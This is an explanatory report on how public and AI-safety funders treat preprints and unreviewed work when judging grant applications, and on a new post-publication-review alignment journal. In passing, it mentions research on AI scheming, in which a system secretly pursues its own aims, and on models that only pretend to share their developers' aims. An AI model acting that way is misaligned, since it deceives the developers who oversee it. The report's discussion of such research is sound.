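Each funder decides how much a preprint counts in a grant application. Since 2016, many public and charitable funders have chosen to accept preprints. Most of them specialise in medicine, so they might pay for a study of whether a diagnostic model is reliable but rarely for one on whether chatbots deceive their developers. Their rules are still useful examples for other funders. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, is a more likely source of money for AI safety. It accepts proposals in any field of science under its 2027 work programme (ERC, 2026) and also welcomes researchers based at industrial laboratories, according to its *Information for Applicants*.

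### The case for judging the work itself

Grant panels consist largely of researchers, who already assess unreviewed manuscripts when they referee for journals and conferences, so they can presumably do the same for a funder. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) consulted scientists on the question in late 2016. NIH (2017) reported that respondents felt reviewers should be able to tell a final product from an interim one and draw their own conclusions about its validity.

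A panel member has many applications to read, however, while a referee has only one paper, so the argument works best if the funder limits the reading. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) does this in its Investigator Grants, which pay for a researcher's salary and research programme. Under NHMRC's *Investigator Grants 2027 Guidelines* (2026), applicants choose up to ten of their best publications from a ten-year period, any of which may be preprints. For each one, they explain its quality, its contribution to science and their own role in it. Publications make up 35% of the total score.

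NHMRC tells reviewers to judge quality by features such as the rigour of the design, the use of statistics and whether the results are reproducible, not by the number of publications or the standing of the journals. By these criteria, a careful preprint should score higher than a sloppy article in a famous journal.

Reviewers can still use other substitutes for reading a paper. NHMRC lets applicants quote citation counts in their explanations, and a preprint posted a few months ago will have few citations. According to feedback from NHMRC's reviewers, applicants who scored well had also "justified the quality, significance and impact" of their publications. A busy reviewer may mark the explanation more than the paper, which favours applicants who write well about their own work.

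Waiting for peer review hurts junior applicants most, because they have fewer other papers to show. The ERC's Starting Grants are for researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years. The ERC expects applicants to have shown independence, for example through at least one important publication as main author or without their doctoral supervisor. The deadline for the 2027 grants is 14 October 2026, 20 days after NeurIPS announced its decisions. If NeurIPS rejected an applicant's only independent paper, no other major conference could review it before the deadline, so a panel that counted only accepted papers would see no evidence of independence.

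Applying with a thin record is also risky, because researchers whose 2026 ERC Starting Grant proposals scored B or C at the first stage cannot apply to any of the ERC's main 2027 calls. During the Australian dispute, Group of Eight chief executive Vicki Thomson also warned that the Australian Research Council's (ARC) preprint ban could "disproportionately" discourage and disadvantage junior researchers, according to Research Professional News' *Universities urge ARC to review preprints ban* (2021).

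A paper can also lack acceptance for reasons unrelated to its quality. Canada's health research agency described preprints as an important outlet for negative results, confirmations of earlier findings and attempts to reproduce them, which most journals don't typically publish. A team that tries and fails to reproduce a safety evaluation may have done valuable work that reviewers consider not novel enough. In its manual for grant reviewers, the agency told them to treat all such forms of communication equally when judging quality and impact, and not to regard some as "second class". The manual is quoted by ASAPbio, which collects funders' statements on preprints.

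### Page limits, padding and preliminary data

Some scientists opposed the NIH's plan. In its response to the consultation, the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2016) argued that preprints could undermine the page limits on applications. An applicant who runs out of space could put the remaining data and methods in a preprint and cite it. A published paper can also contain extra material, but an applicant can't get one published in the week before a deadline. AAI wanted reviewers to treat preprints like progress reports, which are also not peer reviewed.

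France's national research agency took nearly the opposite view in 2020, allowing preprints in application bibliographies "in particular to reference preliminary data", in ASAPbio's translation. Both positions are reasonable. Preliminary data help a panel judge whether a project is feasible, and a public preprint lets specialists examine those data more closely than a paragraph in the application would. But a panel should not have to read a 60-page preprint to understand a short proposal. Funders can accept preprints and still require the application itself to contain all the information needed for assessment, as NHMRC does.

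Funders have also tried to limit strategic posting. In 2018 the NIH clarified that applicants could not send in a new preprint after submitting an application, because the update procedure was only for unforeseen events. The UK's Medical Research Council worried about "salami-slicing", or dividing one study into several small papers. When it began accepting preprints in 2017, it required them to have a permanent identifier and be less than five years old, reasoning that most findings in preprints later appear in peer-reviewed papers.

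The age limit makes sense in biology, where a preprint should have become an article by then. It would work badly for a conceptual paper on AI risk that its authors never submitted anywhere but researchers still cite. The paper would become ineligible just when a panel could judge it by how others had used and criticized it.

### Four uses of a preprint

Funders differ in the purposes for which they accept preprints. The table groups some of their rules by the part of the grant process they affect. The dates show when each funder announced or adopted its position. Many of the entries come from ASAPbio's collection, which mostly covers 2016 to 2021, so applicants should check whether a funder has changed its rules since.

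| Use of the preprint | Examples |
|---|---|
| Source cited in the proposal | NIH, which never restricted reference lists; UK Medical Research Council (2017); French national research agency (2020) |
| Part of the applicant's track record | NIH (2017); ERC (2017); NHMRC (2021); Future Leaders Fellowships of UK Research and Innovation (undated) |
| Output reported to the funder | Wellcome Trust (2017); NIH (2017); Howard Hughes Medical Institute (2017) |
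| Requirement of the grant | Aligning Science Across Parkinson's (2019); Fast Grants (2020); Alex's Lemonade Stand Foundation (2020) |

The NIH's 2017 change mainly concerned track records and reporting. *Reporting Preprints and Other Interim Research Products* (2017) allowed researchers to cite preprints and claim them as products of NIH funding, starting with applications due on 25 May that year. Under its current policy, *Interim Research Products*, the NIH expects anyone who claims a preprint as a product of a grant to make it public, acknowledge the funding and declare competing interests. The preprint must also state clearly that it is not peer reviewed. Anyone who reads the preprint therefore sees the warning, whereas the Australian Research Council's label appears only in the application.

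For its 2019 programme, the ERC planned to explicitly allow preprints in applicants' track records if they were freely available on a preprint server. For 2027, it asks for up to ten "research outputs" that show how the applicant has advanced the field, a term broad enough to cover preprints. Panels see this list at the first stage, alongside a proposal of at most five pages, and each panel advances no more than 44 proposals to the second. Panels can therefore reject an application because of the applicant's track record before anyone reads the detailed methods.

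In 2017 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US funder of biomedical research, adopted a policy that was almost the reverse of the Australian ban. When the institute periodically reviews its laboratory heads, they submit a selection of important papers. From 2018, it would not consider a paper still under review at a journal unless the author had posted it as a preprint. Posting a paper let outsiders read and criticise work the institute was relying on, even if it did not make the paper itself any better.

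### Forum posts and system cards

Most of these rules concern preprints, but much AI safety research appears in other forms. NHMRC requires a preprint to be in a recognised scientific archive such as arXiv. It also says that each version should have its own DOI and that applicants should include only the latest version. A LessWrong post or a system card on a developer's website would probably not meet the archive requirement.

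NHMRC lets applicants nominate "any publication type" that best illustrates the quality of their research, so an applicant could perhaps list a company report they wrote. Reviewers would then have to judge a document that its publisher may be able to change or remove without notice. Depositing a copy in a public archive would be safer, if one will take it.

The NIH defines interim research products as complete, public research products that are not final, and says preprints are a common form. A long forum post with methods, data and results might qualify, but a short post proposing an experiment probably would not, because it isn't complete. A funder of AI safety research could set clearer conditions for every format, requiring a fixed version, a date, named authors and enough detail for an assessor to check the claims. These conditions would admit careful forum posts and exclude preprints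 that leave out their methods.

### Preprints that never reach a journal

Biomedical funders often treat a preprint as a step towards journal publication. Shahid Jameel, then head of the Wellcome Trust/DBT India Alliance, said in 2018 that his organisation told reviewers to take preprints "very seriously as work in progress", but added that "preprints cannot perpetually remain preprints". The European Molecular Biology Organization considered preprints in applications for its postdoctoral fellowships but also required at least one first-author article in a peer-reviewed journal. This kind of requirement prevents applicants from building a career entirely on unreviewed work while still letting them show their newest results.

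The same requirement would exclude some AI safety researchers. Someone who has spent five years writing technical reports at a nonprofit may have no reviewed article as first author. A funder might reasonably want evidence that this person can satisfy critics outside their own circle. A reviewed paper can provide that evidence, but so can an independent team reproducing the results or a developer changing its tests because of them.

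NHMRC is more flexible. Its open science policy, which also covers grants from Australia's Medical Research Future Fund, requires grantees to make at least one version of each paper free to read immediately (NHMRC, 2026). A preprint is enough if it carries a licence that lets anyone reuse the work with credit. NHMRC encourages researchers to seek peer review afterwards "where feasible", but does not require it for open access.

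A few funders have gone further and required preprints. Fast Grants, set up in April 2020 to support COVID-19 research, told grantees to post every manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The Wellcome Trust had introduced a similar rule in 2018 for results with a significant public health benefit, such as those from a disease outbreak. In an emergency, a correct result may be useless if it arrives six months late. Aligning Science Across Parkinson's faces no such emergency but still required grantees to post papers no later than their first submission to a journal. It also treated applicants' past use of preprint servers as one sign of commitment to open science.

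Under the 2020 policy of the Michael J. Fox Foundation, which also funds Parkinson's research, grantees should write up results that never become articles and post them as working papers or preprints. A similar rule in AI safety would make it harder for grantees to quietly abandon a study because a safeguard performed better or worse than they had hoped. Alex's Lemonade Stand Foundation exempted review articles from its own preprint requirement, so under a similar rule, arXiv's ban on unreviewed surveys would not prevent a grantee from complying.

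A strict posting requirement would need an exception for dangerous details. A paper that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards may have to wait until the developer has fixed the flaw. NHMRC's standard for sharing data, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", would be a sensible starting point for papers too.

The Gates Foundation's 2021 policy encouraged grantees to post submitted manuscripts and later versions under an open licence, but its open-access rules did not require this. Researchers could therefore decide when a result was ready, although those most worried about competitors could also wait.

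### Anonymous review at conferences

Because NeurIPS allows preprints under the authors' names, its anonymous review relies on reviewers not searching for them. According to Zhou and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues found that more than a third of reviewers at two leading computer-science conferences admitted to searching online for papers assigned to them. Other reviewers may recognise a paper without searching because they have already seen it on arXiv or social media.

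Reviewers may score a paper differently if they know who wrote it. Sun and colleagues analysed 5,027 submissions to a major computer-science conference and found evidence that anonymous review reduces bias. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that less confident reviewers were more likely to give higher scores to papers by well-known authors. These reviewers may rely on reputation when they are unsure of the science, although well-known authors may also write better papers. Any such bias could be worse in a small field such as AI safety, where a few companies and nonprofits are widely known and reviewers can often guess which one ran an experiment.

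The Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, used to impose an embargo to protect anonymity. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants recalled that authors had to stay anonymous for two months before submitting a paper, which meant "no preprinting, no tweeting". The association had dropped the rule shortly before his interview. He said that many conferences had lifted such restrictions, and that he could now post papers at any time, whereas he used to post them after acceptance.

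An embargo prevents reviewers from looking up a paper's preprint, but it also leaves authors unable to prove that they had an idea first. Participants in the study described intense pressure to publish quickly. One said that researchers used to spend a year on a good problem but now look for "low-hanging fruit", and must do it fast or give it up. Under the embargo, those who finished a paper near the deadline had to keep quiet about it while others released similar results.

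It could also conflict with a funder's rules. A grantee who had to post a preprint no later than submission could have satisfied both only by finishing the paper more than two months before the deadline. The funder wants other researchers to see results quickly, while the conference wants reviewers not to know who wrote the paper. Allowing preprints and asking reviewers not to search for them favors speed, but puts unknown authors at some disadvantage.

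Preprints also complicate judgements of originality. Suppose two teams independently discover the same flaw in a safety evaluation, and one posts a preprint three weeks before the other submits its paper to a conference. A reviewer who counts the preprint as earlier work may reject the paper as unoriginal, even though the second team had already finished its experiments. But if reviewers ignored all preprints, authors could present someone else's year-old discovery as new. A conference can deal with both cases by requiring authors to discuss preprints posted before a cut-off date and telling reviewers not to hold later ones against a submission. Even then, a reviewer who has read the first team's preprint may find the second paper less exciting without meaning to.

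### Journals and a reviewed track for alignment

NHMRC tells its grantees that most journals accept papers that have already appeared as preprints, but advises them to check a journal's policy before submitting one. Zhou and colleagues note that some journals still regard a preprint as prior publication, which can hurt the paper's chances of acceptance, and that others have unclear policies. It is safer to check before posting the preprint, because preprint servers generally keep submissions permanently. An author who later learns that the intended journal objects may have to choose another.

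Researchers seeking formal acceptance for alignment work gained another conference option when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a special track on AI alignment at its 2026 meeting. In its call for papers, AAAI (2025) invited work on subjects including oversight of AI systems, safety evaluations, governance and control of systems that may surpass human intelligence. Reviewers were to consider whether a paper addressed a central problem in making AI safe, engaged with earlier alignment research, offered a new method or perspective, and evaluated its approach well enough.

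Full papers were due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November, just over three months later. The organisers planned to announce a first round of rejections on 12 September, so researchers rejected then could submit elsewhere after six weeks. This schedule is fast enough for an annual grant round. The criteria allow a new analysis as well as a new method, though researchers with a purely conceptual argument might struggle to show that they had evaluated it sufficiently.

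### Whether acceptance still affects scores

Telling assessors to ignore publication status may not change how they score. The NIH's consultation is weak evidence of this because respondents were predicting what reviewers would be able to do. Zhou and colleagues' participants complained about recognition, but this is also weak evidence because the participants did not see how panels reached their scores. NHMRC's feedback on successful applicants is closer to actual scoring. High scorers justified the quality of their papers, were first or last author on at least some of them, and clearly described their own part in the work. None of this requires a journal to have accepted the papers, but the feedback does not compare preprints with journal articles.

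A funder could test the effect directly by giving two groups of assessors the same application, with the same paper attached, and describing the paper to one group as a preprint and to the other as an accepted article. A higher average score in the second group would show that acceptance affected the assessors' judgment. That could be reasonable, since acceptance means that other experts have examined the paper. The funder would learn more by repeating the test with specialists who had time to read the paper closely. If the specialists who were told it had been accepted still gave much higher scores, they would probably be relying on the label more than on the work.

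The same experiment should vary the authors' names. Grant applications are not usually anonymous, and a panel that stops looking at journal titles may pay more attention to an applicant's employer or reputation. The ERC, for example, asks applicants to list examples of "significant peer recognition" alongside their research outputs. It describes its panels as multidisciplinary, so some members assessing an AI safety proposal may know little about the field, although they can ask outside experts for help. The conference study of less confident reviewers suggests that these members are the most likely to be swayed by a famous name. An unknown researcher with one excellent preprint would then gain little from a rule that allows preprints, unless someone on the panel reads the paper.

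## How AI safety funders judge research without peer review

Funders that specialise in AI safety employ or consult people who can follow the research, so they have less need of peer review than a general research council, which may have nobody on its panel with that knowledge. Specialist funders choose projects from short applications, conversations with applicants and evidence of past work. This is quick and lets them fund people with no reviewed papers, but critics object that members of a small community end up judging one another.

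### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The institute's partners include other public agencies, charities and companies such as Anthropic.

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute set out a two-stage process for the first round. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the project, 500 on the deliverables and timetable, and 200 on the budget. They also listed, with links, the five most relevant previous outputs by themselves and their collaborators, "e.g. publications, patents, preprints, products". A researcher could therefore list preprints and software without any journal articles.

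The eligibility rules required the applicant's organisation to be an academic institution, a registered nonprofit or a company, so a new nonprofit with no reviewed papers could qualify. The institute mentioned independent researchers elsewhere in the guidance, but its eligibility statement had no category for them.

Assessors judged each expression of interest on five criteria:

1. Relevance: the project addresses a well-defined problem and fits the programme's aims.
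2. Feasibility: the methods are clear, and the timetable and budget are realistic.
3. Innovation: the work goes beyond incremental improvements.
4. Actionability: the project will produce tangible outputs, and the applicants know how these will reach people who can use them.
5. Delivery: the team has the expertise, experience and track record to do the work, and its budget is reasonable.

The five outputs are most relevant to the last criterion. The institute did not publish weights for the criteria or tell applicants whether a reviewed paper would count more than a preprint.

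In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, or about one in eight, and funded 60 of those. It based most of its rejections on first-stage applications of about 1,200 words and a handful of links.

The institute had planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. If every applicant listed five outputs, the assessors had more than 4,000 to review. The institute set this timetable before it knew how many people would apply, so shortlisting may have taken longer, but even a month would have been too short to read most of the outputs closely.

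The plan gave each shortlisted applicant four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped to improve the proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the final version, so that no one judged a proposal they had helped to write. Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute uses a similar design for its smaller Challenge Fund, which offers academics and nonprofits up to £200,000 per project.

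The institute also checks the work after awarding a grant. It normally pays grantees monthly in arrears if they report on agreed milestones, and its staff review a final report to see whether the grantees delivered what they promised. The guidance does not require a peer-reviewed paper for payment, although an individual funding agreement could.

It is unclear how much money the first round distributed. The UK AI Security Institute announced that a total of £27 million was available for alignment research, but on the programme's home page, *The Alignment Project*, it says more than £27 million has already been awarded. The programme is now closed to applications, and the institute considers a similar one unlikely in 2026.

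### Coefficient Giving's 2025 call

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. It has put more than $205 million into groups working on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving.

Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, invited proposals for technical safety research in early 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered grants, typically between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation. The funder issued separate calls for AI governance and for better capability evaluations.

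Applicants first sent Open Philanthropy a 300-word expression of interest, which it expected to answer within two weeks. If the idea looked promising, it asked for more about the research plan, organisation, timeline and budget. This information and a short video call would probably be enough for a small grant, but larger grants required further discussion. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving a full proposal, about half the time NeurIPS takes to review a paper.

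Open Philanthropy told some applicants to "revise and resubmit", a term journals use for papers they might accept after changes, but it was judging plans for research that had not yet been done. Its description of these steps did not mention peer-reviewed papers. Publications may still have mattered, because each research area had its own eligibility criteria and evaluators could ask about past work during the investigation.

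Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, including tests of whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. It acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and not an objective ranking of importance. Favouring familiar areas is sensible for a funder that relies on its own judgement, since evaluators are more likely to spot a bad plan in a subject they know, but it gives good ideas in unfamiliar subjects less chance of support.

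The bar was higher for more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems much more intelligent than people. Researchers doing conceptual work already had the fewest ways to get their work judged by outsiders. Evaluators had some reason to be cautious, since a 300-word summary is a poor way to judge a long argument, but their caution makes it harder for these researchers to build any track record.

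### Scores at the ARM Fund

The ARM Fund supports work to reduce risks from advanced AI. Members of its team previously made grants through the Long-Term Future Fund, another charitable fund active in AI safety. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one person, called the principal investigator, assesses an application in writing and scores it from -5 to +5. Other fund managers are invited to read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score passes a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3".

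If two managers give a proposal 5 and a third gives it -2, the average is 2.67, so the proposal succeeds if the threshold is 2.5 and fails if it is 3. A less exciting proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 3 succeeds either way. This is in some tension with the fund's stated willingness to back projects that will probably fail but could do great good, because such projects are likely to divide opinion. The scores are also not fully independent. Managers see the principal investigator's assessment before giving theirs, so one persuasive write-up could sway them all.

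The ARM Fund favours applicants whose previous work was valuable, especially if it was related to the new project. It is also open to people with no experience in AI safety if they show "other signals" that they may do great work, which it does not list. These might include a degree from a famous university or a recommendation from someone the managers trust.

The fund cites Robert Miles's series of explainer videos as its example of a successful bet. Its team first paid for them through the Long-Term Future Fund, when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. Peer review would have helped little with that decision, because the managers had to judge whether Miles understood the subject and could explain it. They also wanted to learn whether videos would work.

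Before paying out, the fund sends approved applications to other reviewers, who check matters outside the managers' expertise, particularly charity law. Nearly all applications pass. This stage protects the fund from legal trouble but does not reassess the science.

### Why a funder might ignore review status

An AI researcher argued in an online forum that most papers are bad, peer-reviewed or not. The researcher thought review status was useful in fields where the best people all seek peer review, because its absence then suggests incompetence. Its absence means much less in AI, and especially in safety, because many good researchers there think little of peer review and don't bother with it.

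As an example with invented numbers, suppose a field produces 100 good papers and 100 bad ones, and journals eventually accept 90 of the good papers and 30 of the bad. Of the 80 papers that no journal accepts, only 10 are good, so a funder loses little by ignoring them. Now suppose researchers never submit half of the good papers, so journals accept only 45 of them. That leaves 125 papers that no journal has accepted, of which 55 are good, and a funder who ignores them misses more than half of the good work in the field. Nobody knows the real figures for AI safety, so the example shows only that the argument is coherent.

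The same researcher considered the name of a reputable industry laboratory somewhat stronger evidence than peer review. Such laboratories hire selectively, and their staff have colleagues who can criticise a draft. But a laboratory's name is better evidence that its researchers are skilled than that its account is complete. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. A funder who trusts the name will also tend to favour people who already have well-paid jobs over equally able researchers at obscure universities.

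Funders can also learn about applicants by talking to them and their former colleagues. On a video call, an evaluator can ask a series of follow-up questions, which is harder in the written exchanges between conference reviewers and authors. The evaluator can ask why an experiment needs a particular model or what the team will do if the first result is negative. Someone who has merely borrowed an idea will probably struggle to answer. Former colleagues can say whether the applicant finishes projects, which may be unclear from a published paper with six authors.

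References work best when the evaluator knows the referee. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently hired for his team, told Transformer that vetting applicants was much easier when he already knew them, and that he had to vet strangers from scratch. He was talking about recruitment, but a funder with hundreds of applications has the same reason to prefer familiar names.

Funders also have to decide whether a project is worth the money, while reviewers judge whether the claims in a finished paper are sound. A funder may reasonably support a project that has a 20% chance of success. Paying in stages lets the funder stop before a bad choice becomes expensive. This is a good reason to take chances on applicants, but it does not make the preprints in their applications any more reliable.

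### The charge of insularity

Celia Ford made the most detailed criticism of this system in her Transformer article. She described a field in which funders, nonprofits and AI companies share staff, friends and offices. Many of the funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. Ford's sources generally thought people handled these overlaps in good faith, but she argued that the overlaps at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

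An evaluator who has followed someone's work for years may know it better than three conference reviewers who have a week to read it. But the evaluator and the applicant may have learned the subject from the same people and share the same blind spots. Ford cited a paper whose authors feared that research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago. They observed that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour, and warned that people worried about dangerous AI may be too quick to see it. A funder with the same worries is badly placed to correct for this bias.

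Insiders may also fail to notice that someone else has already done the work. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability avoid mainstream venues and tend to reinvent existing methods. A conference reviewer from the older field might notice the duplication in minutes, but a grant evaluator would need to know that field's literature or ask someone who did.

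Funders' tastes can influence what a field studies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Researchers may have had better reasons for choosing the subject, and his opinion is not evidence of how much money influenced them. But Open Philanthropy has admitted that its evaluators' knowledge shaped its list, so the general concern is hard to dismiss.

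Outsiders have difficulty interpreting the signals that funders use. A physicist who wants to move into AI safety may not know which forum posts impress evaluators or whose recommendations matter to them. Outsiders who want to use the research cannot tell from a well-known funder's support whether a specialist checked the earlier results or simply trusted the applicant.

Several readers of Transformer thought the criticism was unfair or out of date. One wrote that the organisations bringing people into the field now recruit well beyond effective altruism. Another pointed to the UK AI Security Institute's efforts to involve academics and claimed, without giving a source, that most participants in MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, publish at main conferences.

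The Alignment Project's results offer these readers some support. Its 60 projects cover fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and the UK AI Security Institute highlighted three of them. One is led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour. Another, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The third is from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These examples show that a specialist funder can reach well beyond its usual circle. But the institute picked them as illustrations and all three involve eminent academics, so they don't show how an unknown outsider would fare.

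Outside assessors could reduce the problem without slowing every grant. A funder might pay two specialists from a neighbouring field to comment on its largest awards, where a mistake would waste the most money. The Alignment Journal will also rely on philanthropic money, according to *An alignment journal coming soon*, so founding a journal will not automatically separate the people who judge research from the people who do it.

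### Should grantees have to publish?

In *Publish or Perish*, David Krueger (2023) suggested that funders use their money to push safety researchers towards academic publishing. He treated the researchers' reluctance to write papers as an incentive problem and concluded that their funding needed to be "conditional on you producing legible outputs". He also suspected that not publishing could protect researchers from competition, since anyone interested in their topic would have to come to them, though he said he was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

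Some commenters on Krueger's LessWrong post objected that writing papers takes time away from research. One had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. This commenter thought that, for some projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would halve the amount of research and communication with other safety researchers, or do more harm than that if it changed what people chose to study. The commenter worked on a subject close to neuroscience and believed that blog posts had brought their ideas to far more neuroscientists than journal papers would have for the same effort.

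Another reply was that researchers are the wrong people to decide whether a paper is worth writing. A researcher does all the work of writing it, while most of the benefit goes to others who can build on it. Someone who decides that a paper isn't worth their time may therefore be making the wrong choice for the field. This is a standard argument for subsidy, and it gives funders a reason to pay for publication even when grantees would rather skip it. But it doesn't show how large the benefit is, and the first commenter doubted that it was large enough.

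The two sides also disagreed about which incentives do more harm. Academics already have strong reasons to exaggerate small results and follow fashion, so a publication requirement could bring the same habits into safety research. But a commenter who writes for both journals and forums warned that people outside academia can easily convince themselves they are making progress. Reviewers might quickly find that the work repeats something its authors had never read.

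Another objection was that thousands of academics already depend on publishing, so a dozen more would change little. Someone replied that those academics are not paid to work on the right problems. This reply is persuasive if safety researchers have ideas that mainstream researchers would use once they could understand them. One commenter who had shown forum posts to people working in machine learning reported that some could not judge them at all, and paraphrased one reaction as "I can't even say it is wrong".

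Several participants saw preprints as a compromise because authors must explain their methods and cite earlier work, but avoid months of review and possible rejection. Others pointed out that turning a forum post into a PDF was not enough for arXiv to accept it. One had successfully adapted two pieces, but only after rewriting and expanding them considerably. Conceptual work has become harder to post as a preprint since arXiv introduced its 2025 rule on surveys and position papers.

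Krueger wanted researchers to try machine-learning venues, but a funder could require legible outputs without requiring acceptance. A clear, complete paper can still be rejected for lack of novelty, and some subjects have few venues where editors and reviewers are receptive. Growiec, an economics professor who had co-written a paper on existential risk and economic growth, complained about the difficulty in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*. If an established academic struggles to publish, a grantee with no academic experience who needed an acceptance to keep funding could lose it for reasons that have little to do with quality.

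Funders could more reasonably require a public write-up that a specialist outside the grantee's circle can follow, and ask for conference submission where a suitable venue exists. They should then pay for the extra work. Commenters suggested hiring technical writers, or having one person convert the best forum posts into papers, so that each researcher wouldn't have to learn the conventions. This would reduce the burden that opponents of a requirement complain about, but it wouldn't help when a paper lacks a necessary experiment.

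### Evidence on funding decisions

No published data appear to show whether peer-reviewed papers improve an applicant's chances with AI safety funders. The Alignment Project invited applicants to list preprints, but its assessors may not have given them the same credit as conference papers. Open Philanthropy's staff may have considered publications even though its first application was short.

The UK AI Security Institute has published a list of the projects it funded, so a researcher could count how many funded applicants had peer-reviewed papers. That count would reveal little about whether peer review influenced the decisions without the same information about rejected applicants, who might have such papers just as often. Even a large difference could arise because experienced people write better proposals and have had more time to publish.

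The institute could investigate this with its own records by noting which of the five outputs in each application had passed peer review, then comparing success rates among applicants with similar experience, institutions and topics. Comparing the rates at each of the two stages would be more informative. If reviewed papers helped applicants reach the shortlist but made no difference afterwards, assessors were probably using peer review as a shortcut when they had little time to read.

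## Adding review to preprints: the Alignment Journal and other schemes

Some researchers want to keep the speed of preprints and add peer review after release. Readers would get results immediately, and later readers, including grant panels, would also get an independent assessment. A specialist funder could then compare its judgement with that of reviewers outside the grant process. The Alignment Journal, which opened for submissions in October 2026, is an attempt to do this for AI alignment research.

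### Why review after release?

Forum readers already review some work, but unevenly. The founders of the Alignment Journal argued that a few popular papers released online attract deep scrutiny, while the rest often get no close reading by an expert. Nobody is responsible for reading a post that attracts no comments, and universities give researchers little credit for commenting on posts. The founders offered no figures, but someone could test the claim by counting how many posts in a random sample of technical posts received a comment from a specialist who had checked the argument.

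Conferences find reviewers for every paper, popular or not, but the reviewers may not know the subject. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference on training AI through rewards, announced on 29 October that it would start taking submissions all year. Its organisers explained that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, availability can matter more than expertise. They added that when all decisions are due on the same day, some papers get less attention than they deserve, for example because a reviewer doesn't submit a review. The organisers had run such a system and had no stake in the argument about AI safety.

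The mismatch is probably worse for theoretical safety research, which draws on decision theory, game theory and philosophy as well as machine learning. A proof about when an AI agent would choose to modify itself needs reviewers who know decision theory, and a machine-learning conference may have few of them. According to the Alignment Journal's founders, traditional journals cover the older disciplines, but their reviewers often don't know the alignment literature.

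Specialist venues can also match papers with unsuitable reviewers. ILIAD, which runs conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, published nine papers from its first meeting in 2024 (ILIAD, 2025). The editors gave each author two other randomly chosen submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The papers took more than eight months to appear, about twice as long as review at NeurIPS.

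When a paper is released before review, other researchers may build on a flawed result before a reviewer finds the flaw, and some will never see the correction. But most authors who would use a scheme like this already post preprints, so for them later review adds a check without adding any new risk.

### How the Alignment Journal works

The journal began by inviting selected authors to submit. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open for submissions. Its home page listed work under review, including a paper on how people could control AI agents without approving every action. It is unclear whether the journal had published anything by then.

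Authors must first post the paper under their own names on arXiv, SSRN, PhilPapers, PsyArXiv or ECCC, a server for theoretical computer science. An editor then decides whether the paper deserves review. If it does, the journal lists it publicly and any researcher can volunteer to review it. Editors also recruit reviewers, using suggestions from a language model, and typically invite at most one person the authors proposed.

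Letting people volunteer to review attracts readers interested in the paper, as a forum does, while the editor still decides who is qualified. It also exposes rejections, because anyone can see that a listed paper was never published. The founders of the Alignment Journal accept that this may put off some authors, but say that several machine-learning conferences already make rejections public and that most of the feedback on the idea has been favourable.

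The journal's reviewers know who wrote the paper. The founders consider it "hopeless" to hide authors' names, because papers first appear as preprints and language models can help guess the author. They are probably right, but the journal gives up some protection against reviewers who favour famous names. It will depend more on finding reviewers who know enough to judge the work itself.

Authors, however, do not learn the reviewers' names during review, and the discussion stays private. Under the founders' tentative plan, the journal names the reviewers if it accepts the paper, except in unusual cases. If it rejects the paper, the authors may publish the discussion, but the reviewers remain anonymous. A junior researcher can therefore criticise a senior one without fear of reprisal. The founders acknowledge that a reviewer could also unfairly get a good paper rejected and never be held accountable.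 Since reviewers get public credit only when the journal accepts a paper, those who want recognition may be a little more lenient.

Authors who publish in the journal cannot publish the same work in another journal or at a conference, a restriction that ILIAD's proceedings did not have. A young academic must therefore choose between specialist reviewers at an unproven journal and the prestige of a conference such as NeurIPS.

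### Editors and funders

Eight senior editors make the Alignment Journal's scholarly decisions. They usually recruit another researcher to handle each paper, and the full board hears appeals. According to the journal, the board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, and Andrew Saxe, who studies neuroscience and machine learning at University College London. Vanessa Kosoy, another member, works on the mathematics of alignment at nonprofits.

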